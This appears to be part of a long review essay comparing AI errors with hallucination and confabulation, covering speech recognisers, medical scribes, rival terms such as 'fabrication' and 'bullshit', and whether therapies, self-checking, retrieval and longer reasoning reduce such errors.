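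*The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) helps to distinguish failing to follow the sound from inventing a fluent sentence. The researchers studied two recognisers with much less capacity for language modelling than Whisper. The first, a CTC model, labels each short slice of sound without using the text so far, while the second, an RNN-T model, has a small network that uses that text. When the researchers bypassed the last block of each encoder, the CTC model mostly produced garbled fragments and the RNN-T model mostly repeated itself. They had an LLM classify 354 outputs, including those from control conditions, and it classified none as a fluent invention.

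In ordinary use, fluent inventions were rare in both recognisers. The researchers flagged transcripts for checking, nearly always because they shared no run of four words with the correct text. One wrong word can cause this in a short sentence, and most of the flagged transcripts had ordinary recognition errors. The LLM judged 1 of the 185 flagged transcripts from the CTC model to be a fluent invention, and 8 of the 116 from the RNN-T model. It checked 700 unflagged transcripts from each model and found two more, both from the RNN-T model. Wang and colleagues similarly found that a CTC recogniser produced text for only 13.5% of the city-sound clips. These comparisons are not conclusive, because the models differ in training as well as design, but they suggest that recognisers get transcripts wrong when they make poor use of the sound, and that a strong language model makes the wrong transcripts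 read like real sentences.

De Boer and her co-authors can reasonably reply that, on the predictive account, people also hallucinate when expectation outweighs the evidence of the senses, so a strong prior in Whisper does not make its errors any less like hallucinations. Context also influences Whisper's encoder, which processes the sound before the decoder produces any text. Glazer and colleagues made 700 synthetic recordings like the "white lice" one, and Whisper produced the expected word in 153 of them. Disrupting parts of the encoder restored the correct word in 130 of those 153, and disrupting parts of the decoder did so in 126.

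The objection therefore weakens the contrast with LLMs more than it weakens the comparison with hallucination. Whisper and LLMs both fall back on likely text when they lack evidence or fail to use it. They still differ in that Whisper's output is meant to match a recording, but this is a difference in the task more than in the mechanism.

### Models that take in sound or images directly

Some models belong on both sides of the division. Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 model, joins the encoder from Whisper large-v3 to a Qwen language model, and it can both transcribe speech and answer questions. If Whisper's inventions are hallucinations and a chatbot's are confabulations, it is unclear what to call those of a system built from parts of each.

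Glazer and colleagues gave it the same 700 recordings. It chose the expected word in 251 of them, or 36%, compared with 22% for Whisper. Both systems use the same encoder, so the difference must come from the language model or from how its developers trained the combined system. A stronger language model may well make such errors more common.

*HalluAudio* (2026) asked several models what the speaker says in a recording that contains no intelligible speech. Their answers included these:

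| Model | Answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | A statement about the rising cost of going to university |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | "She asked if I had seen the movie." |
| MiMo-Audio | "Thank you for watching!" |
| Qwen2-Audio | "Kids are talking by the door." |
| Kimi-Audio | "I don't know." |
| Step-Audio 2 Mini | "There is white noise." |

The first four answers report speech that is not in the recording, so they fit the functional sense of hallucination. They also resemble provoked confabulation, because the question they answer has a false premise, as the questions about Princess Lolita did. Both descriptions are accurate, and the answers give no reason to prefer one over the other.

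Qwen2-Audio probably memorized the sentence about kids. When Glazer and colleagues gave its language model unfinished versions of the sound, it produced that sentence for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever language the speaker used. They suspect the sentence comes from a collection of acted speech in the training data.

Images raise the same difficulty, as o3's answers about missing charts showed. A model that receives a chart and reports a bar that isn't there would be a clearer case of hallucination, because there would be an image for its report to match.

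Other errors fit neither word, because the words in the signal reach the model correctly but it does the wrong task. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) reports that recognisers built on LLMs sometimes translate speech that they should transcribe, or carry out an instruction spoken in the recording.

Such models can at least use words to decline to transcribe. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned "[no audible speech]" for some recordings and marked single words as unintelligible in others. It did this even when there was speech to transcribe, so a model can also decline wrongly. *Back to Basics* (2026), which tested recognisers under difficult conditions, calls for systems that withhold a transcript when their confidence is low.

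### Medical scribes

AI medical scribes record and transcribe a consultation, then summarise the transcript as a note for the patient's file, so they perform both of the tasks that the article compares. Burke and Schellmann reported in 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians used a scribe from the company Nabla, built on a version of Whisper that Nabla had adapted to medical language. Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. They also mentioned a Whisper transcript from another setting that referred to a nonexistent drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics".

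Suppose a note lists a drug that nobody mentioned during the visit. The error could have arisen in several ways:

| Transcript | Summary | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Has an invented sentence about the drug, written over a pause | Reports the sentence accurately | Closest to hallucination, in the recogniser |
| Is accurate | Adds a drug that suits the diagnosis | Closest to confabulation, in the summariser |
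| Has a garbled version of another drug's name | Replaces it with a real drug that seems to fit | Mishearing, followed by gap-filling |

The note could be identical in all three cases. A saved transcript would show whether the summariser added the drug, but only the recording could distinguish a sentence the recogniser invented from one it misheard. Nabla's tool erased the recordings, for what the company called "data safety reasons", and relied on clinicians to edit and approve each note. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". A doctor who remembers the visit may still notice and delete the extra drug, but could not tell which kind of error produced it.

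## Other names for these errors

When an AI scribe's note includes an invented drug, a doctor may not know whether the error came from the speech recogniser or the summariser. She then cannot tell whether to call it a hallucination or a confabulation. Several other names avoid this problem because they apply however the error arose. Their supporters mostly prefer them for other reasons, such as protecting patients from stigma or discouraging people from thinking that software has a mind.

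### From filling in pictures to false answers

Computer scientists first used "hallucination" for something they considered useful. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, trace the term to image research in 2000. Software that enlarges a small, blurred photograph has to fill in missing detail with pixels that look right, and researchers called this hallucination. They also used the word for filling in missing parts of a picture and for generating whole new pictures.

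The same filling-in became an error when people wanted accuracy. Photo-captioning systems mentioned objects that were not in the picture. In 2017, researchers described machine translations that were "often quite fluent but entirely unrelated to the input". Researchers working on automatic summaries used "hallucination" for content that disagreed with the source document. In all these systems, as in Whisper, the output can be compared with an input, so Whisper's invented sentences fit this older AI sense rather well. A chatbot's false answer about the title of a dissertation fits it less well, because the question contains nothing for the answer to contradict.

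The looser use spread with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions outside computer science before then. They searched 14 databases for work from January 2013 to October 2023 and collected 333 definitions, which shared no core meaning. Even translation researchers described hallucinations differently, as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" and "abnormal and unrelated". The search missed many papers because they cut 17,000 Google Scholar results to 89 by looking for exact phrases, but finding more definitions probably wouldn't have produced agreement.

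*On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, a 2026 report on medical scans, still describes the definitions as inconsistent and in some cases contradictory. Kim and colleagues found four different definitions in their audit of conference papers.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Many researchers keep the word and divide it in two. In the report on medical scans, a factual hallucination contradicts verifiable knowledge, and a faithfulness hallucination violates the user's instructions or the source. *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* gives examples from online shopping:

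| Type | Customer's question | Chatbot's answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | How big is this phone's screen? | 6.70 inches | It is 6.50 inches, but the training data had the wrong figure |
| Factual | Is this coupon still valid? | Yes, until 10 September | The date had passed, and the shop had not updated its rules |
| Factual | Does this sunscreen have SPF 50+? | Yes, and it has "nano-repair technology" | The product has no such ingredient |
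| Faithfulness | What is the address for returns? | Steps for changing a delivery address | The answer is to a different question |

An answer can fail on one count and pass on the other. Suppose a hospital letter mistakenly gives a dose as 50 mg when the patient takes 5 mg, and a chatbot summarises the letter:

| Dose in the summary | Faithful to the letter | Factually correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | Yes | No |
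| 5 mg | No | Yes |
| 500 mg | No | No |

This division provides much of what de Boer and her co-authors want from the psychiatric words. It separates Whisper's invented sentences, which are unfaithful to a recording, from a chatbot's invented references, which are false statements about the world. It also covers cases that the psychiatric words fit badly. A summary that changes a dose is unfaithful, and so is a description of a chart that nobody supplied, whichever kind of system produced it.

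However, it does little to distinguish errors by their causes. The chatbot in the shop examples repeated someone else's mistake about the screen and made up the ingredient in the sunscreen, yet both answers count as factual hallucinations. A clinician would not call the repeated mistake a hallucination or a confabulation.

The case for keeping "hallucination" is mainly practical. Most of the research uses the word, so a doctor who searched only for "confabulation" or "fabrication" would miss much of it. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review published in November 2026, still uses it and sorts the errors into factual, context-conflicting, input-conflicting and citation hallucinations. A broad word also avoids assuming a cause too early. The review cites a study that linked more than 64% of the medical hallucinations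 it identified to limits in reasoning rather than missing knowledge, whereas "confabulation" would suggest that missing knowledge caused them all.

The two words can also be used together. The report on medical scans adopts Farquhar and colleagues' definition, which makes confabulations one type of hallucination. But even an established word is less useful when its meaning is unclear. Reported rates of invented text for Whisper ranged from 1% to nearly 100%, partly because researchers counted different things under the same name.

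### Fabrication and falsification

Some critics prefer terms from the rules on research misconduct. In *ChatGPT*, an editorial in the journal Schizophrenia, Emsley (2023) describes asking the chatbot for help with a study of antipsychotic drugs and brain structure. ChatGPT suggested looking at the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Emsley, who edits the journal, was surprised and asked for supporting literature. ChatGPT gave five references. One led to a real study that did not focus on the thalamus, and three were untraceable. When Emsley asked it to check an incorrect reference, it apologized and gave another incorrect one, and its third attempt was no better.

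Emsley calls "hallucination" a charitable misnomer and prefers "fabrication" and "falsification", two terms defined by the US Office of Research Integrity. Fabrication is making up data or results, and falsification is manipulating, changing or omitting them so that the record misrepresents the research. ChatGPT had done something like both, because it made things up and also misreported the content of real publications.

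The distinction is useful because anyone can discover an invented reference by looking it up, but discovering a false account of a real article requires reading the article. In a study that Emsley cites, 47% of 115 references from ChatGPT were fabricated, 46% were real but inaccurate, and only 7% were real and accurate, so a count of fabrications alone would have missed nearly half of the bad references.

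These terms are difficult to use because they normally imply an accusation. Emsley concedes that "confabulations" would be a better description if one assumes no malicious intent, but then compares ChatGPT to a colleague with pseudologia fantastica, or compulsive lying. One can still call a reference a fabrication simply because the article does not exist, without taking a view on what produced it. For a similar reason, Maleki and colleagues favour "fact fabrication", which covers many of the same errors without a link to illness.

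### Misinformation

Thornton, whose letter had proposed "confabulation", gave up the word within a month. In *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations” and How Healthcare Professionals Can Mitigate* (2023), Hatem, Simmons and Thornton accept Brender's reply that "confabulation" might also attribute lifelike properties to software and raise the question of sentience. They recommend "AI misinformation" instead, because people who know nothing about AI can understand the term and because it neither stigmatises patients nor suggests a living thing.

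They also asked ChatGPT for an accurate word, and it produced "misinformation". This is weak support, particularly in an editorial that warns doctors to verify what chatbots tell them.

"Misinformation" works well as a warning to the public, who only need to know that a statement may be false, but it is much less useful to someone trying to fix the system. An expired coupon, a popular myth and an invented drug are all misinformation, and each needs a different remedy. The word also fits poorly when a chatbot answers a question about opening hours with directions to the shop, because the directions may be accurate.

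### Whether the psychiatric words stigmatise patients

In a 2023 article in Schizophrenia Bulletin, Østergaard and Nielbo make the fullest objection on behalf of patients. According to Maleki and colleagues' summary, they make the usual point that AI has no sensory perceptions, and also argue that the term "hallucination" is harmful because it associates software errors with a symptom of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia, and so may undermine efforts to reduce stigma.

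Hatem and colleagues repeat the objection that calling AI errors hallucinations could stigmatise patients, but they cite no measurement of whether this usage changes attitudes to patients. The harm is plausible because the AI sense implies an unreliable source of facts, while a person who hears voices may know that they are not real and be entirely reliable about everything else. Hatem and colleagues also describe the term as stigmatising to AI systems, which seems inconsistent with their wish to avoid attributing lifelike qualities to those systems.

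Replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" would not remove the problem. Maleki and colleagues point out that "confabulation" is also linked to mental health conditions, and the heavy drinking behind many cases of Korsakoff's syndrome carries its own stigma. The word may do less harm now because few people know it, but that protection would weaken if newspapers began using it for chatbots. De Boer and her co-authors use both words in their comparison. If that comparison passed into everyday speech, people could come to associate chatbot errors with patients who confabulate as well as those who hallucinate.

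This objection is about a label, so it is separate from the worry about "AI psychosis", the idea that conversations with chatbots may harm vulnerable people by feeding delusions. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025) notes that writers should keep the two apart.

Brender's point about lifelike properties applies to "hallucination" too, since the word suggests something that perceives. A writer who treats the comparisons to hallucination and confabulation as purely functional can explain that they don't imply such properties, but readers who see only the word in a headline won't get that explanation.

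### Less common proposals

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes another proposal, "AI mirage", from Mills and Angell. The term attributes the illusion to the person reading the output rather than to the software. Freire and colleagues' own term, "linguistic pareidolia", does the same. It refers to seeing a mind in fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. The table lists "AI mirage" beside three terms that Maleki and colleagues found in the literature.

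| Name | Meaning | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AI mirage | A misleading appearance of understanding or reliability | A correct answer can give the same false impression |
| Delusion | A false response | It is another psychiatric word, and it implies a firm belief |
| Stochastic parroting | Repeating training data or its patterns without understanding | It covers true output as well as false |
| Hasty generalisation | Too strong a claim from too little data | It fits a bad inference better than an invented title |

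### Bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for claims made without caring whether they are true. A liar, by contrast, has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, gives the example of a politician who tells an audience that the people make their town wonderful. The politician neither knows nor cares whether this is true, as long as the audience thinks he is sincere.

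Hicks, Humphries and Slater made the best-known case for applying the word "bullshit" to ChatGPT in 2024. They define soft bullshit as speech or text produced without concern for the truth and without the intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. Hard bullshit includes that intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and that whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether one can attribute intentions to it.

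"Bullshit" has an advantage over "hallucination" and "confabulation" because it describes how a language model produces text, whether the result is true or false. The model produces "The capital of France is Paris" and a nonexistent reference by the same procedure, so a name for a malfunction is misleading. Hicks and his colleagues write in their conclusion, which PsyPost quotes, that calling the mistakes hallucinations "isn't harmless", because it suggests that the machines misperceive something and are still trying to report it.

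But indifference to truth is hard to identify in software. Developers now train models partly on problems with checkable answers, and researchers have found internal signals that help predict whether an answer will be wrong. A model's output can therefore depend on something related to truth. Defenders of the word "bullshit" could reply that such a signal is not a concern for truth, since only something with attitudes can be concerned. But then anything without attitudes would be indifferent, including a pocket calculator, and nobody calls a calculator's answers bullshit.

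Fisher raises a different problem. Bullshitting requires saying something, which on the usual philosophical view requires intentions. Stones on a beach may happen to spell "hi", but they haven't said anything. If a language model has no mental states, it isn't a speaker, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

Fisher keeps the word "bullshitting" but redefines it. Fisher defines "mindless bullshitting" as responding to a request for facts with a factual statement, without first assessing whether the statement is true. Engineers could add that assessment, for example by having the model check a draft against other sources or retrieve the answer from a database. A model that did this would no longer be bullshitting under Fisher's definition.

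Fisher illustrates this with a question about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. Fisher knew of no such event. In October 2023, ChatGPT produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992, in which Major emerged soaked and smiling. A month later, it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of the incident. It looked as if the system had begun checking its output, but Fisher does not claim that it had, because other users were still getting false stories from similar prompts.

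Under this definition, "bullshitting" is a poor name for errors because it covers some correct answers and excludes some false ones. A chatbot that correctly names the capital of France without checking is bullshitting, but one that copies a falsehood from a bad website is not, because it made some attempt at verification. Fisher accepts that the sources need not be good. A system that checked every statement and released only the false ones would not be bullshitting either, although Fisher compares it to a liar.

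It is also unclear how much checking a model must do to avoid bullshitting in Fisher's sense. The familiarity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku do not assess the answer itself, so the model was probably bullshitting when it gave the false answer about Karpathy's paper. A model that works through a question in writing and rejects its first answer is harder to classify.

*Output first*, a conference talk by Wyatt (2026), develops Gunkel and Coghlan's proposal that whether something is bullshit should depend on the output, not the process behind it. Drawing on an account by Florian Cova, Wyatt concludes that some but not all language-model output is bullshit, and that the models are bullshitters only in a rather weak sense. This fits ordinary speech better, since a correct and well-supported answer no longer counts as bullshit. But it gives up what distinguished "bullshit" from rival terms, which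 was that the word applied to true and false answers alike because of how the model produced them.

### The case against any mental word

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit", even as metaphors. They start from a theory by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, in which a metaphor uses a familiar subject to explain a less familiar one. People who say "I'm a little rusty today" use what they know about machines to describe a mind. Pantsar and Fabry identify three ways in which this can fail:

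- **Too little similarity.** "Snakes are just big worms" leaves out the fact that a snake may be deadly.
- **No workable match between the parts.** "Mathematics is poetry" sounds promising, but they know of no good account of what corresponds to what.
- **An unclear starting point.** "Life is hell" explains little, because people disagree about hell and know more about life.

They then apply these tests to the three words:

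| Word | Why it fails, according to Pantsar and Fabry |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Definitions vary. Chatbots have no conscious perception. Hallucination belongs to perception, whereas producing language is a kind of action. |
| Confabulation | Definitions vary. Chatbots have no personal past to misremember. People confabulate partly to make sense of their own lives, and nothing suggests that chatbots do. |
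| Bullshit | Chatbots have no agenda and do not engage in activities as people do. The version with intent changes the subject to the intentions of developers, or to those that users imagine. |

Pantsar and Fabry argue that specifying the memory disorder meant by "confabulation" would make the term clear, but would also make it obvious that chatbots differ from people with the disorder, since a chatbot does not remember events from its own life. They answer the defence that the words are only everyday labels by arguing that everyday concepts vary too, and that some people may take the labels literally and start relying on a chatbot as they would on a person. They suggest "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" or "wrong" instead.

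Pantsar and Fabry's standard of similarity seems too strict, because it would exclude "rusty", their own example of a successful metaphor. Minds cannot rust, but the word works because lack of use affects a skill somewhat as it affects a hinge. Pantsar and Fabry could reply that this similarity is informative and that the similarities for chatbots are not. But then chatbots' lack of experiences or a past would not be enough to rule out a comparison. One would have to judge each comparison by whether it helps people understand the errors.

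The results for confabulation are mixed. Gap-filling has explained little, in patients or in software. Moscovitch's account of failed search and checking fits the errors about half-familiar names quite well, and calling those errors "wrong" would not lead anyone to look for that pattern. Smith and colleagues hope for this kind of benefit when they write that a better metaphor "can lead to new ways of understanding". Still, Lindsey and colleagues found the familiarity features by examining the network, and their method did not depend on the clinical comparison.

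The plain words are also too broad. "Wrong" covers both an outdated coupon and an invented ingredient. Pantsar and Fabry could answer that plain descriptions can be as specific as needed, such as "cites an article that does not exist" or "changes a number in the source". Such a description is better than any of the three metaphors when a doctor reports an error in a patient's file, because the next reader will know what to check.

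### Does the choice of word change trust or blame?

Nearly everyone in this debate assumes that the words have practical effects. In a Scientific American article that Live Science reprinted as *ChatGPT isn’t 'hallucinating' — it's just churning out BS*, Hicks and his colleagues warn that attributing agency to programs may shift blame away from users and programmers. Brookings, a US research institute, makes a similar point about laws that describe software as making decisions. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive. They note that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its GPT-4 report that "hallucination" could mislead people about how the model learns, but kept using the term.

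A United Nations University article argues that the word mystifies the error, and explains instead that the system always gives an answer and has no built-in way to admit ignorance. This plain explanation is out of date, so it can mislead as badly as a metaphor. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines many questions about unfamiliar names, and the explanation is even less accurate for the Gemini 4 models.

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same chatbot error under different names and compared their trust or blame. The claims that "hallucination" excuses companies, and that "bullshit" or "confabulation" would make users more careful, are therefore untested. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) had 162 people compare a chatbot's apologies for bias, fabrications and factual errors. It varied the error and the apology, but not the word for the error.

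The nearest evidence concerns grammar. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, asked students to read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people who followed the advice went to hospital, and one died. One version made the AI the agent, as in "Dr. A.I. made an error", while the other presented it as an instrument the company had created. The 122 students in the final sample rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

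| Average rating | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Responsibility of the company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Responsibility of the patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

These averages barely differ, but they are a rough guide because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. Petersen and Almor found an effect only when their statistical model accounted for experience with AI. Students with little experience held AI more responsible when the text made it the agent (p = 0.032), but experienced students did not. According to the model, the agent version also reduced the responsibility students assigned to the company (p = 0.036), even though the company's raw average was slightly higher in that version.

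The result is weak evidence because the p-values are close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and the two texts differed in more than grammar, since only the agent version described the advice as an error. Petersen's (2025) dissertation, which also used eye-tracking, reports that agentive wording can make people hold the AI more responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones. If that holds for the names of errors, "bullshit" and "fabrication" could shift blame towards the software at least as much as "hallucination", because both words describe something an agent does.

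A study of short videos suggests that plain language may do little to correct such impressions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched a video presenting language models as companions attributed more developed cognitive and emotional capacities to the models than other participants did. Videos presenting the models as machines or tools changed people's attitudes to the models but not their beliefs about the models' mental capacities.

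## What the comparison can do for AI and for psychiatry

The comparison can be useful to researchers even if it makes a poor label. According to News-Medical, de Boer and her co-authors expect it to help both AI research and psychiatry. They liken uncertainty estimates and consistency checks for AI to cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to question their hallucinations. They liken extra computation to the resources that sleep restores. They also hope that research on AI errors will help psychiatrists understand symptoms.

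### What therapy does for voices and false memories

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for people who hear voices focuses largely on their beliefs about the voices. Brand, Badcock and Paulik (2022), in *Changes in positive and negative voice content in cognitive‐behavioural therapy*, describe an eight-session programme. In the first four sessions, clients identify what triggers their voices and practise ways of coping. In the last four, they re-examine beliefs such as "I am worthless" and "the voice knows all". They may still hear the voice afterwards, but they have less reason to fear it. *Clinical Correlates of Compliance, Appeasement and Resistance in Command Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of 46 people with psychosis, which suggested that re-examining a voice's supposed power may relieve distress better than trying to reduce the voices.

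Cobandag and Sigala (2025) pooled eight trials in *The effectiveness of non-pharmacological treatments for auditory verbal hallucinations* and found that cognitive behavioural therapy modestly improved the symptoms of hearing voices, by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.76). This means the average treated patient did better than about 65% of the comparison group.

In *AVATAR versus cognitive-behavioral therapy for medication-resistant auditory hallucination*, Hsu, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined 26 trials with 2,273 participants whose voices had persisted despite medication. They did not find CBT significantly better than psychoeducation, in which patients learn about their illness, but only 36 people received psychoeducation, so the analysis could easily have missed an effect of 0.40. However, smaller trials tended to report larger effects, which suggests the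 published estimates are somewhat too high.

This therapy resembles an uncertainty estimate more than a correction. Semantic entropy, for example, leaves a chatbot's answer unchanged but gives the reader a reason to trust it less. The therapy, however, changes the beliefs of the person who hallucinates, while the estimate informs the reader rather than the chatbot. The choice of therapy is also odd, because if a chatbot's errors resemble confabulation, as the article argues, the comparison should be with a treatment for confabulation.

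*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* tested the treatment on 20 patients. In each of nine sessions, patients learned 12 items, such as a picture of a guitar or a short news story, and tried to recall them immediately and again ten minutes later. The therapist then went through every error and showed the original material again. She also told patients that not answering was better than guessing. The tests before and after treatment used new material, and patients received no feedback on them.

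| Group | Confabulations | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treated, after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
| Waiting list, before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting list, after three weeks | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

Treated patients confabulated much less, and this was not because they declined more questions. Each group had only ten patients, and the researchers did not assign patients to groups at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

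### Asking a model to check its own answer

The simplest consistency check is to show a model its own answer and ask it to reconsider. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tried this with 29 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and in 10 of 28 on school mathematics problems.

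Revision can correct wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. If a model is right at first with probability $a$, revision corrects a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of its right ones, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Two of Zhang's results show how much depends on $a$:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
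| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model corrected the same share of its errors and changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell because it started with many right answers and few errors. More forceful instructions to change an answer reduced accuracy overall.

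Self-checking works best when a model can test its answer against something in the question. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logic puzzles whose solutions had to satisfy a list of conditions. These solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 11% of its answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, where no clue is simply right or wrong, the same model replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse.

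The errors that remain in better models may also be harder for those models to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors on mathematics problems, while a more accurate DeepSeek model corrected only 16.7%. The DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors in 500 problems, so 16.7% is about five corrections.

Zhang and Stav's group both trace this method to earlier machine-learning research on models that criticise and revise their own output, so psychiatry does not seem to have suggested it. The comparison with therapy also leaves out the therapist, who can show a patient the original picture or question a belief from outside. A model that checks itself has no such help, and this difference explains the results better than the similarity does. Metacognitive training, which teaches people with psychosis to notice habits such as jumping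 to conclusions, may be a closer parallel. *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)* (2026) reports an effect of only 0.27 on hallucinations and rates the evidence as weak.

### Checking one model against another

A second model can provide an outside check on the first if the two make different errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured the probability that a second model assigned to the first model's answer. For 12 of 15 model pairs, a low probability identified wrong answers on a broad knowledge test better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

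Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Opus at reviewing Opus's work. Song also discarded one set of same-model reviews because its origin was uncertain, and the remaining ones lack the raw output.

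Taking a vote among models can be less accurate than using the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

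The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance, and that more accurate models did so more often. Two chatbots agreeing on an invented fact is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two witnesses who have never met.

Cross-checking resembles asking a patient's relatives what happened, but Song names peer review, auditing and a 1970s method in which separate teams write the same program as the inspirations. Asking relatives works because they usually have independent knowledge of the patient's life. The AI version often lacks that independence.

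### Supplying documents

Retrieval gives a model information it may not have. Software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* describes a test on 150 urology questions, in which a model with retrieval gave better responses than one without it in 88.5% of cases. A small Llama model with retrieval also outperformed a much larger one without it. When researchers asked about "Aadhises", a disease they had made up, the system declined to answer, as most patients did when asked about Princess Lolita. The evidence in medicine is still limited, since only 5 of the review's 21 sources were empirical studies.

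Retrieval can cause errors too. The same review covers MMed-RAG, a system that answers questions about medical images. Its developers reduced what they call the over-reliance rate from 43.31% to 8.38%, which suggests that simply adding documents had made the model rely on them too much. A false document can mislead a model in a similar way, as the false discharge notes did in the Mount Sinai tests.

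The confabulation treatment is closer to further training than to retrieval. The therapist showed patients the original material, much as retrieval gives a model documents, but she took it away before the final tests, and patients still did better with new material. Retrieval helps only with questions that the documents cover. A patient's diary is a better parallel to it, though engineers hardly needed psychiatry to come up with retrieval.

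### Longer reasoning and the comparison with sleep

The evidence that sleep affects hallucinations is fairly good. In *The effects of improving sleep on mental health (OASIS)*, researchers randomly assigned 3,755 British university students with insomnia to an online sleep treatment or usual care. After ten weeks, the treatment reduced insomnia by 1.11 standard deviations and hallucinatory experiences by 0.24. *Sleep and schizophrenia* (2026) points out that these students were not psychiatric patients.

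If extra computation worked like sleep, longer reasoning would reduce errors. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions, without letting them search for information. For most models, longer reasoning neither improved accuracy consistently nor reduced errors. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, the share rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were answers to questions the model had previously declined.

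Longer reasoning reduced errors in two models, mainly because they declined more questions. In 93.1% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer on SimpleQA, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly. The patients in the confabulation study improved by giving more correct answers, without declining more often.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what reasoning can do. Suppose a question has $m$ equally likely answers, and $I$ measures how much information the trained model has about the right one. However long the model reasons,

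$$P(\text{not correct}) \ge 1-\frac{I+\log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday that never appeared in the training text, $I$ is 0 and $m$ is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time, and random guessing fails even more often. Reasoning can help a model use information it has, but it cannot supply a missing date.

An experiment with GPT-5 mini illustrates the difference. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy on hard research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

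The comparison with sleep therefore leads to the wrong prediction for many factual questions. It also misdescribes the method, because an LLM does not tire and extra computation does not restore it.

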